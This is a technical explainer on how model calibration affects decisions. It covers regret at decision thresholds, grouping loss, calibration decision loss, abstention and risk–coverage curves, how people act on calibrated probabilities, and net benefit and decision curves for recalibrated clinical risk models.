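A hospital that has just bought a model may expect it to be miscalibrated but have no outcome data yet to show whether its predicted risks are too high or too low. Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold that minimises the largest possible regret when the hospital knows only an upper limit α on the calibration error.

If the limit applies to every predicted value, so that no group's gap exceeds α, the answer depends on where t lies:

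- If t is between α and 1 − α, the hospital should keep using t.
- If t is between α/2 and α, it should lower the threshold to 2t − α.
- If t is below α/2, it should treat everyone.

With α at 5 points, a threshold of 4% drops to 3%, and a threshold of 2% drops to zero. A low threshold means that misses do much more harm than false alarms, so understating the risk is worse for the hospital than overstating it. When the limit applies only to ECE, the errors for a few patients could be very large, so the rule is more cautious and the 4% threshold drops to the lowest value the model can predict. For thresholds near 100%, the rule works in reverse.

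For the 1,000 patients, the largest gap is 15 points. With t at 3%, the clinic refers everyone under the rule, which is also the best decision after recalibration. With t at 10%, the rule lowers the threshold to 5%, so the clinic still refers the middle group, whose risk the model overstated. The rule protects against understated risks but leads to extra false alarms.

Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained the model on only a small part of the data, the cautious threshold led to better decisions. With more training data, the larger values of α made the threshold too cautious, and decisions got worse. These results are averages over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a much wider range than a hospital would consider.

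A second test used a model that left out whether patients had suffered hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered it. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The cautious threshold with α = 0.2 removed practically all of this harm. But someone has to choose α before the outcomes are known, and in the tests with more training data, a bad choice led to worse decisions.

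### Grouping loss

Recalibration can't remove grouping loss. In the earlier example, the 700 low-risk patients include 100 smokers with a risk of 28% and 600 non-smokers with no risk, but recalibration gives all 700 a predicted risk of 4%.

With a threshold of 10%, the clinic refers none of them and misses 28 cases. If it referred only the smokers, it would find all 28, with 72 false alarms. Counting a miss as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, that would reduce total harm by 28 × 9 − 72 = 180, more than four times the reduction of 40 from recalibration. With a threshold of 3%, a clinic using the recalibrated model sends all 700 for tests, including 600 non-smokers who don't need them. With a threshold of 30%, separating smokers from non-smokers doesn't change the decision, because both risks are below the threshold.

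Perez-Lebel and colleagues define the grouping loss at a given prediction as the variance of the true risks among the cases that receive it. For the low-risk patients, the variance is 0.0096, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The variance alone doesn't determine the regret, because that depends on how many of the true risks lie across the threshold from the group's average, and how far. It does set limits. If v is the variance, S is the sum of the two costs, and the group's rate c is below t, then

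S × (v − c(t − c)) ≤ regret per patient ≤ ½ × S × (√(v + (t − c)²) − (t − c))

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. For the low-risk group at a threshold of 10%, this gives a total regret of between 50 and 192. The actual figure of 180 is close to the upper limit.

For a given variance, the upper limit is highest when c equals t. Recalibration doesn't help there because acting and not acting have the same expected loss, but many individual patients may be well above or below the threshold. If c is far from t, grouping loss tends to matter less, and a prediction on the wrong side of the threshold is the bigger problem.

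Fine-tuning can reduce grouping loss by retraining part of the model on data from the new task. Stacking can also reduce it, by training a second model on the original inputs and the first model's output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive method, which divides the cases into regions with similar characteristics and recalibrates each region separately. A clinic could, for example, use one adjustment for smokers and another for non-smokers.

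### Does estimated regret predict the benefit?

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formulas on hate-speech detection, where a platform damages its reputation by missing hate speech and loses content and users by removing harmless posts. They combined 6 pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 1% to 99%. For each combination, they estimated the regret from miscalibration and compared it with how much recalibration by isotonic regression actually reduced regret. They then did the same for methods that also reduce grouping loss.

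The table gives r², the share of the variation in the savings that a straight-line relationship with each estimate accounts for.

| Saving | r² with estimated regret | r² with other metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From isotonic recalibration | 0.88 (regret from miscalibration) | Very low for ECE, MCE and two similar errors |
| From fine-tuning, stacking and regional recalibration, beyond isotonic | About 0.5 (regret from grouping loss) | At most 0.1 for calibration errors, Brier score and AUC |
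| From fine-tuning, in total | 0.83 (both kinds of regret) | At most 0.2 for calibration errors, Brier score and AUC |

ECE was therefore a very poor guide to the value of recalibration. This is partly built into the test, since ECE has one value for each model and dataset while the savings vary across 11 thresholds. But ECE misleads real users for the same reason. Someone with a threshold of 5% gains nothing when recalibration corrects predictions of 60% to 45%, however much this lowers ECE.

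The high r² for estimated regret is less surprising than it looks, because the estimate is the same saving calculated from a 15-bin calibration curve. The test still shows that this simple curve was accurate enough to estimate the saving. The correlation was lower for grouping loss, where the formulas give only a range and the variance estimate captures only part of the true differences.

Isotonic regression saved more than the four other recalibration methods, including two newer and more complicated ones, and was at least ten times as fast. It had slightly worsened log loss in the benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug, but log loss grows with the probability given to the wrong outcome, while the cost of a wrong decision is fixed. Fine-tuning and stacking saved more than any recalibration method, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic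 regression.

The researchers chose the costs in this experiment themselves instead of taking them from a platform. They measured total cost but did not report how many hateful posts the models missed. As with the 1,000 patients, some of the savings may have come from raising fewer false alarms while missing more hateful posts.

### Users whose costs are unknown

The regret formula needs a threshold, but a developer often doesn't know who will use the model or for what. A credit agency, for example, may sell the same score to lenders with different cut-offs. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) ask how much the worst-affected user could lose because of miscalibration.

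In their first example, a forecast gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half. It rains on 20% of the 0.4 days and 80% of the 0.6 days, so ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 0.5 or above loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the true rate. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 is worse off, because they carry an umbrella every day when it is worth carrying only on the 0.6 days.

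Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most that any user could gain, on average per case, if the predictions were perfectly recalibrated. The maximum covers every decision problem in which all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, including problems with more than two options. Other payoffs can be rescaled to this range, so a user whose best and worst outcomes differ by £10,000 could gain an average of at most £10,000 times the calibration decision loss per case.

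For the 1,000 patients, if the only choice is whether to refer, the loss is largest at a threshold of 20%. The clinic then refers the 200 patients in the middle group, although their rate is only 8%, and loses 0.030 per patient. Adding a third option, such as a cheaper preliminary test, can raise the loss to about 0.035, because two groups can then get the wrong treatment at once. Both losses are below the ECE of 0.053. ECE adds up the gaps of all three groups, but a single threshold can lie inside only one gap.

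Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss always satisfies

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

For a choice between two actions, the upper limit follows from the regret formula. If the threshold t lies between p and c, its distance from c is at most the gap between p and c. The two losses are each at most 1, so their sum is at most 2, and a group's regret is at most twice its gap. Averaging over the groups gives an upper limit of 2 × ECE. Hu and Wu extend the result to choices between more than two actions.

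The lower limit comes from one decision problem, in which the user states a probability and receives a payoff of 1 minus the squared error. Perfect recalibration raises the average payoff by exactly the reliability part of the Brier score, which is at least ECE².

Two examples from Gopalan and Hu show how far apart models with the same ECE can be. Take an ECE of 0.05:

- **All predictions at one value:** a model predicts 50% for every case, but the event happens in 45% of them. A user with equal costs acts every time and is wrong in 55% of cases. After recalibration, the user never acts and is wrong in 45%. The loss is 0.10, or twice the ECE.
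- **Predictions spread out:** a model's predictions are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. At any threshold, only the predictions less than 5 points above it lead to a wrong decision, and most of those are close calls. The worst-case loss is about 0.0026, close to the square of the ECE.

Hu and Wu use this difference to design a forecasting method that makes predictions one at a time, even when an opponent may choose the outcomes. As the number of forecasts grows, the method's calibration decision loss shrinks faster than any method can guarantee that ECE will shrink.

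The upper limit applies even to users the developer has never met. If ECE is 0.01, users who trust the predictions lose at most 0.02 per case on average, compared with using a perfectly recalibrated version. If the outcomes differ by £10,000, that is at most £200 per case. The limit holds for the population where ECE was measured, and it assumes that users follow their thresholds. It doesn't cover grouping loss, so even a model that predicts the average risk for everyone has a calibration decision loss of zero.

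For safety-critical decisions, the guarantee can also be too weak to help. Suppose the loss is 1 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm, as might be reasonable for a deadly disease with a cheap test. Testing everyone leads to a loss of at most 0.01 per patient, so a guarantee that the model's users won't lose more than 0.02 is useless. For the upper limit to be useful, the developer would need an ECE well below 0.005, which is hard to demonstrate without a very large test set. The regret at the hospital's actual threshold would be more informative.

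Gopalan and Hu say the calibration decision loss is hard to estimate from limited data. They point to a newer measure, cutoff calibration error, which needs fewer cases but gives a narrower guarantee, because it compares the user's result only with adjustments that keep the predictions in the same order.

### Tiny errors next to a threshold

ECE and the calibration decision loss can both jump when predictions barely change. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day, with equal numbers of each. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, and this forecast differs from that by only 0.01 percentage points. But its ECE is about 0.5, and a user who takes an umbrella at 50% or above makes the wrong choice every day.

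Some researchers prefer measures that don't jump. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible value of

average of w(p) × (p − y)

where y is the outcome and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that can't change faster than p does. If w could jump freely, the result would be ECE. In the rain example, w has to be almost the same for 50.01% and 49.99%, so the errors on dry and rainy days cancel out, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.0001. This makes sense for comparing models, since a difference in the fourth decimal place is usually meaningless. But decisions do jump at a threshold, so a very low smooth calibration error doesn't make the predictions safe to act on.

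Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the predictions can limit the damage. The noise has to be large enough to make 50.01% and 49.99% practically indistinguishable. The user then takes an umbrella on about half the days, whatever the weather, and is right about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 50%. If the predictions are on average a distance ε from the nearest calibrated ones, noise reduces ECE and the calibration decision loss to the order of √ε, or roughly 0.01 when ε is 0.0001. Hartline and colleagues also prove that no method that adjusts each prediction without seeing outcomes can guarantee a lower order than √ε.

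In this example, a user with past outcomes could recalibrate 50.01% to 0% and 49.99% to 100%, which would give a perfect forecast. Noise destroys the information that makes this recalibration possible.

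## Passing uncertain cases to people

A system can abstain, deciding a case only if its confidence reaches a cut-off and referring the rest to a person. For a classifier, confidence usually means the probability it assigns to its top class. Abstention prevents harm if the model's mistakes fall mostly among the cases it refers. That depends on ranking, meaning whether the model's confidence is lower for its mistakes than for its correct decisions, at least as much as on calibration.

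### The risk–coverage curve

At any cut-off, coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Coverage in this sense is unrelated to the interval coverage of motion models. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a model assigns one of several diagnoses to each of 1,000 scans, with a confidence of 99%, 95%, 80% or 60%:

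| Cut-off | Scans the system decides | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk | Risk implied by the confidences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 700 | 32 | 70% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 900 | 82 | 90% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 130 | 100% | 13.0% | 9.9% |

The model classifies 870 scans correctly. If it ranked those above its 130 mistakes, the system could decide 87% of the scans without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between this ideal and the actual curve the selective-classification gap. In the example, the gap is 4.6 points at 70% coverage. They trace such gaps to five causes: outcomes that nobody could predict from the inputs, a model that is too simple, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as a change in population.

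The best cut-off also depends on the people who take over. Suppose radiologists get 10% of the referred scans wrong. With a cut-off of 95%, the system makes 32 errors and the radiologists make 30, for a total of 62. Raising the cut-off to 99% reduces the system's errors to 8 but increases the radiologists' errors to 60, so the total rises to 68. The radiologists have taken over 300 scans on which the model was wrong only 8% of the time. (The calculation assumes that radiologists do equally well on all scans, but the scans that confuse a model may be hard for them too.)

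Risk counts all errors equally, so it can hide the dangerous ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model is most confident about the 700 with a predicted 2% chance of disease. If the clinic lets the model decide only those cases, the error rate is 4%, but all 28 errors are missed cases of disease. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their analysis would need to be extended to cover errors that differ in severity.

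### What recalibration changes

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function keeps the confidences in the same order. At any given coverage, the system therefore decides the same scans and makes the same errors, so the risk–coverage curve does not change.

Recalibration is still useful for choosing a point on the curve. Suppose the hospital promises that at most 3% of the system's own decisions will be wrong. The original confidences imply an error rate of 2.7% at a cut-off of 95%, but the actual rate is 4.6%. Recalibration would change 99% to 98% and 95% to 92%, and the hospital would see that the system can decide only the 400 scans with the highest confidence if it is to stay within the 3% limit. The system's errors would fall from 32 to 8, but the radiologists would have to read 600 scans instead of 300.

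The hospital could also move the cut-off to 99% without recalibrating, as with a decision threshold. Either approach needs plenty of held-out scans. Eight errors in 400 scans give a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%, so the true error rate could still be higher than promised. The same error rate in 2,000 scans would narrow the interval to about 1.5% to 2.7%.

If the model were underconfident, recalibration would raise its confidence scores. With the same cut-off, the system would then decide more scans itself, and more errors would go unreviewed.

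The argument fails if recalibration changes the order of the confidences. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes, but Rabanser and Papernot describe the resulting improvement as small. Histogram binning tends to make the curve worse, because it gives many cases the same confidence and leaves the choice among them to chance.

Two-class models are an exception that matters in medicine, because developers usually recalibrate the predicted risk of disease rather than the model's confidence in its diagnosis. If a model gives one patient a 20% risk and another an 85% risk, it is 80% confident that the first is healthy and 85% confident that the second is ill. If Platt scaling lowers the risks to 8% and 75%, the confidences become 92% and 75%, which reverses their order. Recalibration can therefore improve the curve if, for example, the model overestimated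 the risk of disease.

### Detecting a model's own mistakes

Some calibration methods make a model's mistakes harder to find. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most of the methods they studied were useless or harmful for detecting mistakes, because they narrowed the confidence gap between correct and incorrect predictions. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem for many popular methods, including some that change how the model is trained. Its explanation is that these methods often just match average confidence to accuracy.

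Better calibration can make it harder to choose which cases to pass to a person. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, with 99% confidence in the 90 that are correct and 95% confidence in the 10 that are wrong. The model is overconfident, but passing on every prediction below 97% confidence would send a person all 10 mistakes and nothing else. If a new training method gives each of the same 100 predictions a confidence of 90%, calibration is perfect, but no cut-off can separate the mistakes from the correct predictions.

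*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion and argues that, with proper techniques, calibration can help detect failures in certain tasks. Both positions can be true if the effect depends on how a method changes the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, which compared several methods on three image classifiers, support that reading. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the selective-classification gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases.

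They also describe a test for whether a model's ranking could be better. A developer trains a second model to predict whether the first one is right. If the second model's predictions identify mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (October 2025), Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues compared isotonic regression with their own method, which looks at similar images to judge whether a prediction is doubtful and deliberately lowers its confidence if so. They tested both on small photographs in 20 categories, accepting a prediction if its entropy was below a fixed cut-off of 0.4. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, here from 0 (all on one class) to 1 (equal for all classes).

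| Version | ECE | Predictions accepted | Accepted but wrong, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 9.7% | 58.6% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 2.0% | 69.7% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Deliberately lowered confidence | 6.5% | 52.9% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Isotonic regression cut ECE by 80% but increased the number of confident mistakes by more than half. Most of that increase came from keeping the old entropy cut-off of 0.4 after recalibration, which meant that more images were accepted. With a stricter cut-off of 0.3, the isotonic version accepted 55.5% of the images, and its confident mistakes fell to 3.2% of all images, fewer than the original model made at 0.4.

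The same comparison makes the new method look less impressive, because a stricter cut-off for isotonic regression achieves most of the reduction. The new method's test for doubtful predictions was also crude. It flagged 47% of the images, and the model had classified about 62% of those correctly.

*CalArena* (May 2026) benchmarks dozens of recalibration methods on how much each reduces calibration error and how much each harms predictive performance.

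A change in the data can undo any of these gains. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test images more severely, the accuracy of the accepted predictions fell further below the ideal. The same happened with cancer-detection images from a hospital system that had contributed no training data.

### The Basware invoice system

Basware, a Finnish software company, uses AI to read invoices. Six image models each locate five important fields, such as the invoice number and the total. A person checks the invoice unless the system is confident enough about all five fields. Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023) developed a new confidence score for this system in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*. At the error rate that Basware already accepted, the new score raised coverage, the share of invoices that need no human check, from 65.6% to 73.2%.

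Calibration was only the last of four changes:

1. Five new neural networks, one for each field, compared the six models' outputs and learned to recognise when the system had made a mistake.
2. The researchers combined what these networks had learned with statistics on how far the six models agreed, which gave 255 numbers per invoice.
3. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, used these numbers to predict whether all five fields were correct.
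4. Beta calibration turned the XGBoost score into a probability.

The AUC for telling correct invoices from incorrect ones rose from 0.795 to 0.911, so the new score ranks the invoices much better. Beta calibration normally leaves the order unchanged, so it can't have contributed much to this improvement, and the extra coverage therefore came almost entirely from the first three steps. Together, those steps are a practical use of the second model that Rabanser and Papernot propose as a test.

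Kivimäki and colleagues write that abstention doesn't strictly require calibration. They argue that calibration makes a cut-off easier to choose and lets users keep it when the model or the data change. Users can keep the same cut-off after retraining, but someone has to refit the calibration. It is doubtful that they can keep it when the data change, because the old calibration may then be wrong too.

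A system that decides more cases at the same error rate makes more errors in total. If it decides 73.2% of invoices instead of 65.6%, it makes about 12% more mistakes that nobody checks, while people have 22% fewer invoices to inspect. This is probably a good trade for invoices. For cancer scans, the same result would mean more unreviewed misses, unless the hospital kept the share of scans decided automatically the same and used the better ranking to reduce errors.

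The figures come from a test set of about 24,000 invoices, not from live use. The researchers included only single-page invoices whose layout the system recognised, and these may be easier than the rest. Some of the hand-entered answers used to check the system were also wrong, and Kivimäki and colleagues expect that correcting them would improve the results.

### Do people act on calibrated probabilities?

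*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in the United States that tested whether calibration changes what people do. In the first, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people acted as loan officers. They read a borrower's details and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

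The researchers gave different groups different versions of the predictions. One group saw the original output of a neural network, and another saw the output after isotonic regression, which had cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. A third version added a correction based on prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks and uncertain gains. According to this theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

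w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an earlier survey, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The correction approximately reverses this distortion by displaying more extreme numbers. With the researchers' formula, a calibrated 80% is displayed as 94% and a calibrated 20% as 13%. A fourth version applied the correction to the original output. The last version was a control that displayed corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes.

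Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between predictions and people's actions, which was slightly higher than with the original output in the rain experiment and slightly lower in the loan experiment. Calibration plus the correction gave the highest correlation in both experiments. The difference was significant against every other version except the correction without calibration in the loan experiment, although that version was hardly better than the original output. People's trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, apart from the random control.

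The weak effect of calibration is unsurprising, because the original rain forecasts were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Nobody could notice an error that size from 20 outcomes, since chance alone typically shifts an observed share by about as much. A user with a threshold in mind could still benefit from the better numbers without noticing any improvement, but the experiments didn't test this.

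A higher correlation means that people followed the predictions more closely, but they did not necessarily make better decisions. The loan officers earned a bonus for good decisions, averaging $0.31 out of a possible $2, but Nizri and colleagues do not compare the bonuses between versions. The correlation might also rise simply because more extreme forecasts are easier to tell apart. Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues with a stronger outcome measure, the accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy improved when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

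The correction leaves the displayed numbers uncalibrated, which is a drawback in safety-critical work. A doctor following a guideline to refer at 15% would see 13% for a patient whose calibrated risk is 20%, and wouldn't refer the patient. The correction suits people who decide intuitively, but it could cause people who compare the number with a fixed threshold to miss cases.

### Telling people how reliable the AI is

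*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing an AI's reliability. Its 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more or less than $80,000, using a table of facts such as age and education. Four groups also saw an AI's predictions, which were correct in 32 of the 40 cases. Of these four groups, one was also shown the AI's overall accuracy (80%), another its confidence in each prediction, and a third both its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people.

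The researchers grouped similar people using a decision tree trained to predict where the AI would make errors. Participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%.

The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that its confidence was appropriately low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The last two columns show the odds that people followed each kind of mistake, relative to the group that saw only the prediction.

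| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following a confident mistake | Odds of following an unconfident mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

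Showing people the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their decisions compared with having no AI. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to doubt. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved decisions by 4.5 percentage points, and showing its accuracy on similar people did so by 3.5 points. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the group without AI, whose data they collected separately. Compared with the group that saw only the prediction, the gains were smaller, at 3.5 and 2.5 points.

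Both kinds of case-by-case information led people to reject more of the AI's low-confidence mistakes but accept more of its high-confidence mistakes. People still did better overall, partly because they also followed correct predictions more often. The trade-off could be worse in a safety-critical system, where high-confidence mistakes are the ones human reviewers most need to catch.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later medical article by Gurney, Behzad and three co-authors, bases recommendations for clinical systems on the study but gives a different impression of its results. Its abstract emphasizes information about how the AI performed on similar cases, calling it especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The abstract doesn't mention that confidence scores also improved decisions, with a slightly higher average score. In the original study, people with similar-case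 information followed the AI's confident mistakes more often than people who saw only the prediction. They did so less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. The participants were members of the public guessing incomes, so the study is only indirect evidence about doctors.

### When a person knows something the model doesn't

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that calibrated probabilities are enough for someone with no other information. But organisations often keep a person involved because that person may have information that the model doesn't.

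Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 40 of them have it. Half of the 200 have a family history of the disease, which the doctor knows about and the model doesn't. The same facts fit two very different models:

| | Ill among 100 with a family history | Ill among 100 without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20 | 20 |
| Model B | 35 | 5 |

Both models are calibrated. With Model A, other facts in the patients' records already account for the effect of family history, so the doctor should ignore it. With Model B, the doctor should raise the risk to 35% for patients with a family history and lower it to 5% for those without. If the referral threshold is 10%, the doctor should refer everyone under Model A but only those with a family history under Model B. The doctor sees "20%" either way and can't tell which model it came from. Treating Model A like Model B would mean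 sending home 20 people with the disease.

Where a hospital can record family history, adding it to the model is the best solution, because Model B's patients would then get predictions of 35% and 5%. But the model can't use things that a doctor notices during an examination and never writes down in a usable form.

Multicalibration, a more general proposal, requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, such as smokers, women and patients with a family history. According to Hullman and colleagues, it needs an impractical amount of data in common situations, such as choosing among a fairly large number of diagnoses. The developer also has to know which groups each patient belongs to, so unrecorded information remains a problem.

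Another option is to give the doctor a conformal prediction set, a list of diagnoses that includes the right one for, say, 90% of patients. The doctor can use their own knowledge to choose from the list. Hullman and colleagues object that the list doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely. The 90% is also an average over all patients, so it may be much lower for patients like the one being treated.

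Calibrated confidence scores can't harm the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the model's predictions relate to their own information. It could be argued that they can't harm a doctor's decisions either, because a doctor who knows better is free to ignore them. Behzad and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. Participants followed more of the AI's confident mistakes when they saw confidence scores, but they also made more correct decisions overall. However, the participants had no facts about a particular person that were missing from the AI's data, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who have such facts would use them well. The same is true of the loan experiment by Nizri and colleagues, and in their rain experiment people saw only the forecast.

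## Medicine: recalibrated risk models, treatment decisions and missed disease

Few medical studies observe what doctors do with a recalibrated model. Most take stored predictions and calculate what would have happened if doctors had treated every patient at or above a fixed risk threshold. They usually report the result as net benefit, which counts the correct treatments and subtracts a penalty for the unnecessary ones.

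### Net benefit and decision curves

With n patients, a threshold t, TP true positives and FP false positives,

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the threshold t expressed as odds. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary referrals offset the benefit of one correct referral. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. If π is the share of patients who have the event, treating everybody has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when the threshold is below π.

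A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, ideally over the range doctors might sensibly use. The table gives four points on the curves for the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, 89 of whom had the disease. Net benefit is given in true positives per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Original model | Recalibrated model | Refer everybody | Refer nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
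| 3% | 53.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 34.4 | 38.9 | −12.2 | 0 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 21.4 | −301.4 | 0 |
| 50% | −10.0 | 0 | −822.0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives, but it can rise even when a clinic finds fewer cases. At the 10% threshold, recalibration raises net benefit by 4.4 true positives per 1,000 patients, although the clinic finds 16 fewer cases. The gain comes from sparing 184 healthy people a referral. At this threshold, each avoided referral is weighted as one-ninth of a true positive, so the 184 are equivalent to 184/9 = 20.4 true positives, and the net gain is 20.4 − 16 = 4.4.

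### When a model is worse than no model

At two of the thresholds in the table, the clinic would do better without the original model. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that this depends on two event rates. If s is the share of patients the model flags, then

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (event rate among flagged patients − t)

A model therefore beats treating nobody only if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. The advantage over treating everybody has a matching form:

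(1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − event rate among unflagged patients)

A model beats referring everybody only if the disease rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. At a 3% threshold, the original model leaves out 700 patients, of whom 4% have the disease, so referring everybody would be better. At a 50% threshold, it flags 100 patients, of whom 45% have the disease, so referring nobody would be better.

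The same conditions explain the results of a 2015 simulation study by Van Calster and Vickers, which Hoessly summarises. Models that overstated risk could do worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the overall event rate, because low-risk people crossed the threshold and lowered the event rate in the flagged group. Models that understated risk could do worse than treating everybody at thresholds below the overall event rate, because high-risk people were left unflagged. Neither kind of miscalibration always has this effect, and in a small sample even a well-calibrated model can do worse than treating nobody or treating everybody by chance.

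A model can also fail because it ranks patients poorly by risk. In one of Hoessly's examples, a model that used only age and blood pressure did no better than treating everyone at thresholds from about 10% to 23%. A model with more predictors mostly avoided the problem.

A model can beat both default policies and still be poorly calibrated. At the 10% threshold, the original model in the example flags 300 patients with an event rate of 20% and leaves out 700 with a rate of 4%, so it beats both policies. Recalibration still helps, because 200 of the flagged patients have an event rate of only 8%, which is below the threshold. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) therefore advise researchers to check calibration even when a model beats both policies.

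Net benefit, like expected cost, is a sound guide only if the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of treatment. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011) warn that if a guideline reserves a cheap, effective treatment for people at high risk, a model that overstates risk will appear better than a calibrated one.

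Their own measure explicitly links the threshold to harm by counting years of life without cardiovascular disease. British guidelines at the time recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a 10-year risk of at least 20%. If a drug reduces the rate of disease by a fifth, someone at exactly 20% gains about 0.2 disease-free years, or 71 days, over the decade. Rapsomaniki and colleagues assume that this gain equals the cost of treatment for a person at the threshold. The cost of a year of treatment is therefore equivalent to losing about 2% of a disease-free year.

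### Before-and-after studies

Four clinical studies from 2026 recalibrated risk models and drew decision curves. All four fitted the adjustment to the same patients they used to test it, though two partly corrected for this by resampling. Fitting logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) to the test patients automatically makes the predicted number of events match the observed number, so that match is not evidence that the adjustment will work on new patients.

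**Falls.** The eFalls model estimates the chance that someone will go to hospital with a fall or fracture within a year. Its developers used Welsh records of people aged 65 and over. In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026) applied it to 32,410 adults aged 18 to 65 at an NHS trust in northern England, about 2.1% of whom had such a fall. There were 1.60 times as many events as the model predicted (the observed-to-expected ratio). Recalibration brought this ratio to 1.00 and left the AUC unchanged at 0.777.

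Net benefit was slightly higher after recalibration at most thresholds between 10% and 25%. At 10%, the recalibrated model's net benefit was around 0.002, equivalent to two true positives per 1,000 people, compared with treating nobody rather than with using the original model. From the reported coefficients, a recalibrated risk of 10% corresponds to an original prediction of about 5%. People with original predictions between 5% and 10% would therefore newly qualify for preventive care, which should mean fewer missed falls and more false alarms, though Chen and colleagues don't count either. In an earlier test on older people in Bradford, the same model had predicted more than twice as many falls as occurred. Recalibration there would have lowered the predictions, so at a fixed threshold the number of missed falls would have stayed the same or risen.

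Using one adjustment for everybody can leave predictions too low for some groups, such as people with learning disabilities. The 1,771 people in this group had 5.8 times as many falls as the original model predicted. Chen and colleagues report perfect calibration slopes and totals for every subgroup after a single recalibration of the whole cohort, but this is impossible. The group's original slope was 0.80 and the cohort's was 1.22, so a single adjustment would give the group a slope of 0.80/1.22 = 0.66. With the reported coefficients, the adjustment can't do much more than double any prediction, so the group would still have had over twice as many falls as predicted.

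**Diabetes.** *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (Fortuin-de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) tested five diabetes models on three groups of people. The outcome was dysglycaemia, which includes diabetes and the milder rise in blood sugar that often precedes it. The models were designed to predict or detect diabetes alone, so the researchers expected them to understate the risk of dysglycaemia.

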